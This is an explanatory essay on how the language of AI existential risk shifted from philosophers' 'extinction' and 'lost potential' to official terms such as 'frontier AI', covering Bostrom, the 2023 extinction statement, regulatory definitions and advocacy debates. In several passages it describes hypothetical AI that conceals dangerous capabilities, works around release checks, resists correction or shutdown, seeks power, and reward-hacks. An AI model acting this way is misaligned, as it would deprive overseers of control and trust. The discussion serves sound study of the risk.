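# How Governments and Companies Change the Language and Priorities of AI Existential Risk

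## What existential risk meant before governments and companies took it up

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Philosophers, some computer scientists and members of a few online forums developed the idea in the first two decades of this century, mostly without attention from officials. In 2023 ministers, legislators and the heads of AI companies began to discuss it too, but they adopted only part of the older vocabulary. People who draft laws and company policies tend to write about "catastrophic risk", a very large harm usually defined by a number of deaths or a sum of money, and "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Whether this change in vocabulary lost anything depends on what the older terms meant.

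### Extinction and lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Victims can recover from an endurable risk or cope with it. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

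Permanence decides the matter, then, more than the number of deaths. Bostrom left a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade out of the category, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan too, because humanity as a whole could recover from either. From the standpoint of the species, he wrote, even the world wars and the Black Death were "mere ripples". (He added that an endurable risk may still be a very serious one.)

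Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguished four ways humanity could fail. It could go extinct early. It could survive but stagnate, never reaching "technological maturity", his term for roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It could reach maturity in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good order and then ruin its prospects. People may still be alive in the last three cases. For example, a stable world regime that permanently blocked technological change would be an existential catastrophe on this definition even if it killed no one. The 2013 wording also refers to potential for "desirable" development, a word absent from the 2002 definition. The concept therefore depends on a view about which futures are worth having, which is harder to agree on than extinction.

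Bostrom took his reason for caring so much about permanence from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Unlike most people, Parfit saw a larger difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first could carry on a history that might last another billion years. Bostrom calculated that if Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the probability of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save an expected 10⁸ lives, which is a hundred million. He drew from this a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The calculation holds only if lives have positive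 value, if that value adds up, and if it makes no difference when the lives happen or whether they exist already. Bostrom stated these as simplifying assumptions. A reader who rejects one of them can still think extinction would be terrible without giving its prevention this kind of priority over everything else.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that planetary-scale mass suffering ranks lower if humanity survives it. The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020) instead narrowed the term further in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They kept only extinction, because it is relatively concrete and nearly everybody agrees that it matters, and they set flawed and stagnant futures aside partly to avoid a dispute over what makes a future suboptimal. They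 were writing for AI researchers, three years before the summits and statements of 2023. Since researchers had already begun to narrow the term, a later official text that mentions extinction but not lost potential does not by itself show that officials narrowed it.

### The argument about AI

AI took up one short entry in Bostrom's 2002 list of ways the world might end, under the heading "Badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, the builders of a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in practically every field, make a mistake about its goals. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing that person. The disaster requires only an instruction that omits something its author cared about and a system that nobody can stop, without malice on anyone's part.

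Later writers filled in the steps of the argument. AI systems may come to outdo people at planning, research and persuasion, the skills people might otherwise use to keep them in check. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that such a machine could also design a better successor, which could then do the same. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) points out that people struggle to spell out everything they want. The goal a system pursues may therefore differ from the one its designers had in mind, and researchers call the task of making the two match *alignment*. Control and resources help with almost any goal. In the version of the argument published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and summarised in *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), a misaligned superintelligence would therefore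 seek both, and would disempower or kill people either directly or as a side effect.

Its developers might not foresee this. Critch and Krueger describe systems that obscure their dangerous capabilities, either because selection favours systems that do or because a system learns to work around the checks on its release. By the time anyone notices the mismatch, people may no longer be able to correct the system or switch it off, which is what "loss of control" means. They also argue that none of this requires superintelligence, or even artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks). Their example is an economy of automated corporations that becomes able to sustain itself without human workers or customers. Humans would then have no trade leverage over it, and its waste and resource use could kill them, though no single developer would have decided on any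 of it.

These arguments establish that such a catastrophe is possible, but people still disagree about how probable it is. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces much of the dispute between people who fear extinction and people who work on present harms to that disagreement. El Louadi (2025), a sceptic, reports in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that he found no sustained self-improvement, no autonomous strategic awareness and no lethal misalignment that resisted repair up to November 2025. He thinks sixty years without such evidence should lower anyone's estimate. Bostrom had already argued that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that leaves no chance to learn from it. He is right about the disaster itself, but his argument does not cover precursors. If a system resisted correction on a small scale, that would be evidence of higher risk, so not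 having seen one is evidence of lower risk until one appears. Any account of how people's language about the risk changed therefore needs to date each change and describe what AI systems could do at the time.

### What counted in the places that discussed it

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, in part to study existential risks, as Bloom, Pace and colleagues record in *Existential risk*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's online encyclopedia. MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Critch worked, were also centres. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong, an online forum of the "rationalist" community, as one of many hubs in a wider network. The field was small and, as Andrus and colleagues noted, still had no independent conference in 2021. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and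 Ethics Research* (2025) stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with given resources, whose members came to regard reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed this community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks that shared a jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation. The forums rewarded long arguments that answered each objection, and the forecasting platforms accepted only numerical estimates. Such estimates were common, and Bostrom reported in 2013 that figures of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue". He conceded that they rested on subjective judgment, and they also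 came from people who were likely to be worried about the issue already. A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Critch and Krueger quote, reached beyond that group and found a median probability of 5% for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome of machines that outperform human workers at every task.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) follows Gebru and Torres in tracing the movement to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and argues that these ties make anti-Blackness especially hard to address within AI safety. Bristow and colleagues report the reply that this criticism conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. That seems a fair defence of the case for preventing catastrophe, but a weaker answer to another complaint they report, that a group of highly educated people from similar backgrounds will miss harms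 that fall on others.

Within the field, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already recast the philosophical worry as five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) already counted access to top corporate and political decision-makers among that community's advantages, but it was describing AI researchers and engineers in general, a much wider group than those worried about extinction.

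Critch and Krueger treated the state of the discussion as a risk factor, and listed four ways it could go wrong. The first was alarmism, where people stop listening after too many warnings that prove unreasonable on reflection. The second was politicization, where opinions on the risk become tied to party or ideology, as opinions on climate change have. Researchers might also decide that the information is too dangerous to share, and the secrecy would then stifle collaboration. Finally, the subject might remind people so strongly of science fiction that they would not take it seriously. Critch and Krueger cited research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, so the fear of alarmism can distort the record too. They did not measure any of these problems, but offered them as things to watch for and proposed tracking whether AI researchers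 feel comfortable saying publicly what they believe. All four problems are breakdowns in the discussion, and the list does not cover how its language might change once it reaches officials.

### One sentence in May 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes one of the letter's questions: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Other researchers objected that it put speculative dangers ahead of harms the industry was already causing.

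On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as should dealing with other dangers to whole societies, among them nuclear war and pandemics. The statement gave no probability and made no demand. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories, and Time's article *Dan Hendrycks* later gave more than 500. The list on the center's *Statement on AI Risk* page includes a few people in or near government,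 such as Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, and Angela Kane, formerly the United Nations' high representative for disarmament.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, used the comparison with nuclear war to argue that governments had cooperated to reduce a risk before and could do so again. He used the comparison with pandemics to warn against acting too late, since the public had paid them little attention before COVID-19. He deliberately kept the statement short. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it, and Hendrycks said that a menu of thirty interventions "dilutes the message".

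The one-sentence statement was so short that signatories could read it differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, wrote within days that he had signed it but did not think AI posed a risk of extinction at all. He had taken it to mean that AI was a risk of about the same kind as pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but no cause for panic. His reading is natural because the statement lists pandemics alongside extinction, and Bostrom had counted the great epidemics among the disasters from which humanity recovers. The signatures show wide agreement that AI is among the gravest public risks, but they are a poor measure of how many signatories thought extinction likely.

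Still, the tone changed. *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, a commentary from the same week, noted that "no one laughed" when the question came up at the White House this time.

### Three explanations for a change of words

Social scientists have names for what happened here. *Framing* means presenting an issue so that some causes, harms and remedies stand out over others. A minister who sees AI listed alongside nuclear war will think of treaties sooner than of consumer protection. *Agenda-setting* is how an issue comes to take up officials' time, as when the British government convened a summit on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Securitization* is how people come to treat an issue as a matter of national security. An example is the regime that Hendrycks later proposed with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, in which great powers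 deter one another by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that frames of this kind shape institutions' agendas and narrow their choice of policies. Their evidence is a close reading of three manifesto-like texts, one from each of three camps. This shows how the camps frame AI, but not that their frames caused any ministry to change its agenda or policies. Showing that would require dated documents and lists of who attended the meetings.

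A change of vocabulary has three possible explanations. The same people may be expressing beliefs they still hold in terms officials will accept. Different people may be speaking, each in the words they always used, while the earlier speakers have left or were never invited. Or the technology and the evidence may have changed, so that honest people now describe the situation differently.

These explanations imply different evidence. If advocates are translating, the same person should use one vocabulary with colleagues and another with legislators in the same months. If the speakers have changed, each person's vocabulary should stay the same while different people write, testify and get invited to events. If new evidence is the cause, language should change soon after a datable event, among people who disagree with each other, and in private writing as much as in testimony. New evidence should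 also sometimes make people blunter, which translation for a cautious audience seldom would. More than one explanation can be true at once, and a word can change meaning while remaining in use. Bristow and colleagues give the example of "safety", which by definition would no longer cover biased policing software if people reserved the word for extinction.

El Louadi notes that Good's word "ultraintelligence" has given way to terms such as "frontier AI", and attributes the change to a growing consensus around measurable evidence. That may be right, but he does not check whether the same people changed their terms, or for whom they were writing. Hendrycks organised the extinction statement and later wrote about deterrence, so a change of speaker cannot explain that shift. But he wrote the later work with new co-authors and at a later stage of the technology, so the shift could reflect either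 translation for a new audience or new evidence.

The change in language that most plausibly reflects new evidence runs the other way, towards plainer alarm. Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and that most people could die. He said this while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, so his role changed along with his language. Knowing what he told colleagues in the months before would help to settle which changed first.

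## How advocates choose words for officials

Some advocates have written down how they adapt their vocabulary to officials. In 2023 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, posted *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who talk to non-specialists about AI catastrophes, for instance to influence government policy. Its advice is to choose a term that describes the systems they have in mind and has no needlessly bad connotations for the listener. A term can meet one criterion and fail the other, so it helps to check whether each recommendation rests on accuracy or on tact. The guide covers only names for the technology, not the separate dispute over whether avoiding the word "extinction" is dishonest.

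### Six names for powerful AI

The guide compares "frontier AI", "advanced AI", "general-purpose AI", "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "transformative AI" and "superintelligence", and rates the last two as usually the worst for a non-technical audience. "Superintelligence" sounds like science fiction to many people. It is also likely to divide AI ethics researchers, because it so clearly refers to future systems. The word can also be inaccurate, because it means a system much smarter than people, and a system could be extremely dangerous without being that smart. Speakers who accept this have a reason to avoid the word even among colleagues.

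"Transformative AI" is jargon that could confuse a wide audience, but it might also avoid hype. People who use the term disagree about what it means. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made this measurable by defining it as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. According to the guide, her definition seems to play down effects other than growth, such as extinction. So people worried about existential risk had already given extinction less emphasis in a definition they wrote for their own use, without officials being involved.

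"AGI" is harder to judge. The guide reports an impression that people focused on extreme risks say "AGI" more often than "general-purpose AI". Yet many listeners find it off-putting, again because of science fiction, and some critics hear it as marketing hype from AI developers. Another worry is that talk of AGI could encourage someone to race to build it. "General-purpose AI" sounds less speculative. Drafters of the European Union's AI Act were already using it, and listeners are less likely to connect it with Bostrom or with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. But the term is broader. It covered GPT-4 in 2023 and would also cover a future AGI, so an adviser who says "general-purpose AI" but means AGI may leave an official thinking about chatbots. A commenter on the post quotes Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who regretted the term "AGI" because GPT-3 was already general, he said, and people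 wanted the term to convey human-level competence.

The guide's default recommendation is "advanced AI", which is plain and neutral, but the speaker has to explain what counts as advanced. "Powerful AI" means much the same but might sound more exciting or more frightening, and so make listeners more eager to race, to take precautions, or both. The guide describes "God-like AI" as rhetorically strong but raises a similar concern, that some listeners might want a god on their own side.

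Three specialists in AI governance commented on a draft. One avoided "AGI" because it suggests a single identifiable threshold at which the risk becomes catastrophic, and preferred "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems". This specialist objected to what the term implies about the risk, and that objection would apply with any audience. Another often said "highly capable foundation model" because policy audiences were getting used to "foundation model" from the European Parliament's amendments, and had also begun to say "frontier model", especially since an industry body adopted it. This is translation as the previous section defined it, because the specialist chose words to match the audience's vocabulary.

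The guide and its commenters show that some advocates chose words deliberately for officials, but not how common this was. The post's example of "God-like AI" may be another case. It is an op-ed by the person who, by the time of the post, led the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which was soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name is consistent with him adapting his language for officials, but one person rarely chooses a team's name, and his job had changed as well as his audience.

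### Where "frontier AI" came from

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was due to take part in the Bletchley summit, complained that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI" and that the government had let industry set the agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, asked for his source. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI*, searched for the phrase in a dictionary and two archives. The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for it, but traced the adjective "frontier", meaning at the cutting edge of technology, to a 1955 remark about guided missiles. She also skimmed articles from 2006 onwards in the news database Nexis. Most of the hits were irrelevant, such as "AI is the next frontier", and the phrase itself first appeared in 2018.

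Several early uses of "frontier AI" were Chinese. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported the science minister's plan to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues", and a month later *CIO Magazine* wrote that China led in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Nerlich found only nine articles in the academic database Scopus, the earliest a 2019 paper by Chinese authors on the ethics of AI in medicine. She found that these uses were neutral or positive and lacked the term's later association with existential risk.

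The Nexis results suggest that OpenAI did not coin the phrase. But in the 2018 examples "frontier" describes research, and a government cannot license or inspect a research frontier as it can a particular model. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) also dates the phrase to 2018, and objects to the metaphor because Americans have used the idea of open territory to excuse land grabs and imperialism. The 2023 guide reports a similar objection from one person, but cites signs that the word is popular in Washington, at least among Democrats, such as Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a recent bill called the Endless Frontier Act. It also warns that people who use the word might seem more sympathetic to industry than they are.

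The term became linked with danger in July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) applied it to highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Developers train foundation models on broad data and adapt them to many tasks. The paper gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make new biological or chemical weapons, spreading disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last is the older worry about loss of control, and its footnote cites Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The argument about extinction is therefore in the paper's references, while its definition refers to public safety.

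Four days later, Anderljung and two co-authors published a slightly different definition on the site of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It refers to models whose dangerous capabilities might be enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security". The British government used this definition word for word in September when it explained its taskforce's new name, as the two texts that Nerlich quotes show.

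On 26 July, between those two dates, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body with a different definition. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defines a frontier model as a large model that can do more than "the most advanced existing models" and is useful for many kinds of task. Danger is not part of the definition. Read literally, the definition stops applying to a model once that model is itself among the most advanced in existence. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) fixed this by writing "match or exceed", and kept the industry body's phrase "a wide variety of tasks".

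Stilgoe was probably wrong about who coined the term, but these texts support part of his complaint. Between September and October, the government moved from a definition by governance researchers to one that closely resembles the industry's. Industry influence may explain the change, but so may a practical problem that Anderljung and colleagues had raised. If "frontier" means dangerous, someone has to assess a model's danger before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some of the group therefore preferred to define frontier development as work that pushes at the limits of what AI can do.

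### The newest models and the dangerous ones

"Frontier AI" therefore has two meanings, and official texts often use both. The UK government introduced the summit's scope by describing the risks that AI systems may pose, then defined frontier AI by comparison with the best current models, and then added some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. Someone reading quickly would assume that the newest models and the dangerous ones are the same.

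They were already different in 2023. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models of the time, so it was frontier AI in the comparative sense. But Anderljung and colleagues judged that deployed models did not yet appear to have the capabilities they had in mind, and thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could. (They wrote "could" into the definition because many of the precautions they proposed have to come before anyone knows what a model can do.)

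The opposite case is more worrying. Suppose a company publishes the weights of its best model, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the model turns out to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. Two years later, much better models exist, so the old one is no longer frontier AI under the "match or exceed" definition. But copies on thousands of computers still give the same help, and nobody can recall them. Under the definition by danger, the model stays in the category until, say, better vaccines make its help less harmful. The guide to terms warned of this in 2023, noting that models behind the frontier would also be available to a larger and more varied group of people. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* used the comparative definition and, in the same summary, said open-source models would almost certainly keep improving behind the frontier.

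The meanings also differ in whether they cover narrow systems. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for maximally toxic molecules. Their definition excludes this system because it could do little else, and they suggest more targeted regulation for such systems. The British summit document would include it.

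Specialists seem to manage with the ambiguity of "frontier". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the 2025 AI Action Summit, describes frontier systems as "by definition, novel and constantly evolving". According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, many of which must have since fallen behind newer ones. Here "frontier" seems to mean roughly that a system was near the top when the institute tested it. That does no harm in a research report, but a rule specifying which models a company must test needs a more exact definition.

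### What a definition does in a rule

The fullest survey of this vocabulary is *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2023), which collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Maas argues that no definition is best in general, because some people define AI to build it, others to study its effects on society, and others to regulate it. Engineers may be content with a vague word for a distant goal, but a regulator must be able to tell whether the word applies to a particular model, preferably before its developer has trained it.

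The words used to define a technology affect regulation before anyone drafts a law, because they make some of its features look more important than others. Maas cites work by Murdick and others on how the definition of AI research determines which metrics people use to compare countries, and so which country appears to be ahead. Legislators will consider different laws depending on whether they think their country is ahead or behind.

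After a law passes, its definitions determine whom it binds. Courts in many countries give an undefined term its ordinary meaning, and judges may not read "frontier AI" as the specialists who proposed it did. Even a clear definition can fail if it targets a proxy that diverges from the rule's purpose, which Maas calls "governance misspecification". In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it at first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed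 a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

Maas distinguishes three ways of defining a frontier model, and all of them can fail like this. A regulator can set a threshold of computing power used in training, which is easy to check but may not track what a model can do. If it instead compares models with the best existing ones, it must update its list constantly and leaves out older models that are still harmful. Naming the dangerous capabilities fits the rule's purpose best, and Maas thinks such definitions are the most promising for regulators, but nobody has a reliable way to predict those capabilities before training. He reports that Seger and others preferred "highly capable foundation models" to "frontier AI" partly because of the problem with older models. The specialist who liked that phrase in 2023 gave a different reason, that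 policy audiences already knew half of it.

### One claim for three audiences

A change of noun is a small part of translation. Take the claim that an AI system could take over, meaning that it could gain so much power that people never regain control. A philosopher might put it to a seminar like this:

> If an artificial agent plans and persuades far better than people do, and its goals differ from ours, it will have reason to gather resources and stop us from switching it off. If it succeeds, humanity will probably never recover control, and we will lose most of what the future could have held, even if some people survive.

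An adviser writing to a minister might put it this way:

> Future frontier AI systems may be able to evade human control. Experts disagree about how likely this is, but the consequences could be severe and hard to reverse. We recommend that developers test for this ability before releasing a model.

And a company might write in its safety policy:

> If our evaluations show that a model could significantly undermine human oversight, we will not deploy it until our safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level.

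The version of the argument that a philosopher presents in a seminar explains why an AI system would resist people who tried to stop it, and the audience can challenge each step. But it gives no probability or date and recommends no action. It also depends on the view that most of what matters lies in the future, which many ministers would not accept as a basis for spending money.

The briefing adds two things a minister needs, an admission of disagreement and something to do. It drops the reason why a system would evade control. It also drops the distinction between being able to do something and tending to do it, which Anderljung and colleagues kept when they wrote of systems that develop "the ability and the propensity" to deceive. "Severe" could describe a week without electricity or human extinction, and "difficult to reverse" is weaker than "never". The philosopher would find nothing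 false in the briefing, but a minister could agree with every sentence without understanding that the adviser thinks everyone might die.

Officials can also keep the old phrases and use them for a different concern. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the Bletchley summit, describes the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would "permanently deny us and future generations its transformative positive benefits". Permanence and future generations are Bostrom's themes, and his category of existential risk even includes permanent stagnation. But the danger here is that people will turn away from AI, and the paper presents the other risks as things to mitigate to prevent this. The resemblance may be accidental, though a search for the vocabulary of existential risk would still find this sentence, despite its different argument.

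The company's version is the most precise about what the company will do and when, and an outsider could in principle check whether it kept its promise. It is also the narrowest version, since it concerns one model at one company and could not address a danger that no single developer creates, such as Critch and Krueger's economy of automated corporations. The promise covers only deployment, but a system might resist its makers during training or internal use. The company also decides what "significantly" and "acceptable" mean.

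Two more sentences would improve the briefing by restoring the mechanism and the scale of the harm: "Such a system might resist correction because correction would prevent it from reaching its goal. In the worst case this could lead to human extinction." Brevity alone does not force the adviser to leave these points out, so omitting them is a choice.

### Shared words and different forecasts

In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) objects to this approach. An artist and researcher who attends policy meetings on AI, he describes a "pragmatic vocabulary" that lets people who disagree about whether AGI is coming work together without arguing about it. He argues that this vocabulary is not neutral, because people who thought AGI inevitable shaped it over time, and that anyone who uses other words signals that they are an outsider. He has repeatedly heard people apologise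 for sounding sceptical before they raise a doubt, and insist that they are not sceptics.

The vocabulary also determines which subjects count as political. Everyone can support "safety" and "responsibility", so people can use these words without seeming political, whereas a question about the power of AI companies sounds partisan. Salvaggio writes that participants will then discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society but avoid asking whether the companies might control it. He adds that predictions of superhuman AI within six to ten years make today's systems seem more reliable than they are, so people trust them where they should not.

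His evidence comes from meetings he attended but does not name, so a reader cannot tell how typical they were. He also thinks current AI is brittle and AGI is implausible, but his point about vocabulary does not depend on those views. Even if AGI arrived next year, it would have been a mistake to require people to accept that it was coming before they could join the discussion. Maas shares part of the concern. He writes that terms for future systems can imply that those systems are inevitable, which shifts the question from whether to build them to how to cope with them.

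The objection applies much more to "AGI" and "superintelligence", which name an endpoint for AI development, than to "advanced AI". The specialist who avoided "AGI" because it implies a threshold was trying to assume less about the future. Another of the guide's commenters said "potential future AI systems" to make clear that the systems do not exist yet, and a sceptic could accept that phrase too. "Frontier" falls in between because it suggests a line that always moves forward.

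Salvaggio's view of how science fiction affects officials also differs from the guide's. The guide predicts that it will put people off, while Salvaggio thinks existential risk has persuaded lawmakers and journalists because decades of stories prepared them for it. Krafft and colleagues, whom Maas cites, found that researchers tend to define AI by what it technically does, while policymakers more often define it by comparison with human performance. This finding gives Salvaggio some support, but preferring one kind of definition is very different from being persuaded of existential risk, and neither he nor the guide tested how officials respond.

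The best defence of shared words is that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who thinks takeover almost impossible may still want companies to test models before release, because of fraud or weapons, as does someone who thinks takeover likely. If they had to settle the forecast first, they might never agree on the tests. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, has 24 authors from AI companies, universities and research groups. They disagreed about how to define its central term, and being listed as an author did not commit them to every claim in the paper. They still proposed common standards, including risk assessments before deployment and scrutiny by outside experts. On whether models would come to deceive their users, they wrote only that the direction was unclear and that it seemed rash to dismiss the possibility, which is enough to justify a test.

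Salvaggio concedes that the vocabulary is meant to create common ground, and that officials have little time, so lecturing them about words wastes a rare opportunity. Talk about future systems also doesn't have to rest on faith. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* answers the charges of hype and determinism by limiting speculation to futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. This gives sceptics a limit to argue about, though they may still find it too generous.

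The defence does not answer his complaint about missing subjects. People can agree only on measures that somebody proposes, and the shared word affects which ones come up. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) argues that even "AI" is too broad a term for good policy, because a chatbot that talks to children and an algorithm that sets prices do different harms and need different rules. A meeting about frontier AI may never discuss the pricing algorithm. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that their proposals should be one part of a broader policy that also urgently addresses the risks of current systems, but a summit limited to frontier AI has no obvious place for the other parts.

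Agreement without a forecast of the risk also works best for modest measures. Testing a model before release is worthwhile on almost any view of the risk, but halting development for years is worthwhile only if the danger is large and fairly likely. If people have avoided discussing how likely it is, they will have no agreement to build on when someone proposes a halt. Blunter words then become useful again, including to sceptics. Maas argues that the public can hold companies to account for trying to build AGI even if the attempt fails, since people may not want what the companies say they are building. The public can hardly object to that goal if its officials have only heard it called "advanced AI".

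## Whether speaking plainly of extinction works with legislators

Some advocates think careful wording is partly why officials consider only modest measures. In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI start-up Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, an essay aimed at people in AI safety who wanted AI development to halt but asked officials for something milder. The essay condemns this as lying and cowardice, and predicts that bluntness would achieve more in politics. A British campaign has since tried a similar approach with more than a hundred legislators.

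### The case against asking for less

Leahy and Alfour begin with reasoning they had often heard from colleagues, that stopping progress towards AGI would be good but is infeasible, so an advocate should ask for something feasible. On this view, people who state an extreme belief lose credibility on the feasible proposal, because the belief falls outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable. The advocate therefore speaks tactically while avoiding outright falsehoods.

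Leahy and Alfour reply that hiding a belief in ways that predictably leave others believing something false is lying, whatever the intention. They also think it defeats its own purpose. If an official meets ten advocates who all privately want a halt, but nine ask only for safety tests, the official will conclude that the danger requires only tests and that the tenth advocate is an extremist. Each moderate request makes it riskier to ask for a halt, so fewer people do, and the Overton window never widens. Leahy and Alfour told readers who felt constrained by it that "YOU ARE the Overton window".

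Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises safeguards that depend on what its models can do. They complained that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's organisation, had called its own version a "pragmatic middle ground". As a result, they wrote, people kept telling them that they were a minority even within AI safety. They wanted leading organisations to announce that a sane world would stop all AGI progress, and that if progress continued there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying.

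### Sincere moderates

All of this assumes that the moderates privately agree with Leahy and Alfour, and many of the comments under the essay dispute that. Christiano, whose silence the essay calls the loudest, replied that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this looked costly and politically difficult and would probably need clearer evidence of danger. A campaign on Leahy and Alfour's side of the argument had supplied some evidence for him. ControlAI, then an anonymous group, had hired a truck to circle London's Parliament Square with a video of Christiano giving a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall. He can hardly have been concealing the danger, whatever he thought of a halt. (ControlAI's website soon named its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture.)

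Another commenter, who called their own figures "not well considered", put the chance of doom at about 35% but thought a regulator could bring it below 5% by making good scaling policies compulsory. This person also doubted that a pause in training larger models would help much while chips and algorithms kept improving. Someone with these beliefs who asks for regulation is stating their real preference. Seth Herd described a third position, which he said he heard from most serious people in the field. They think everyone should stop but can't, and that a failed attempt might make extinction more likely, so it is hard to know what to advocate.

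One commenter distinguished describing a danger from recommending a remedy, which the essay does not separate. The commenter agreed that people should say publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not think a generic pause would be good policy. They argued that scientists helped the climate cause by saying that climate change was real, but that pressure on scientists to endorse shrinking the economy hurt it.

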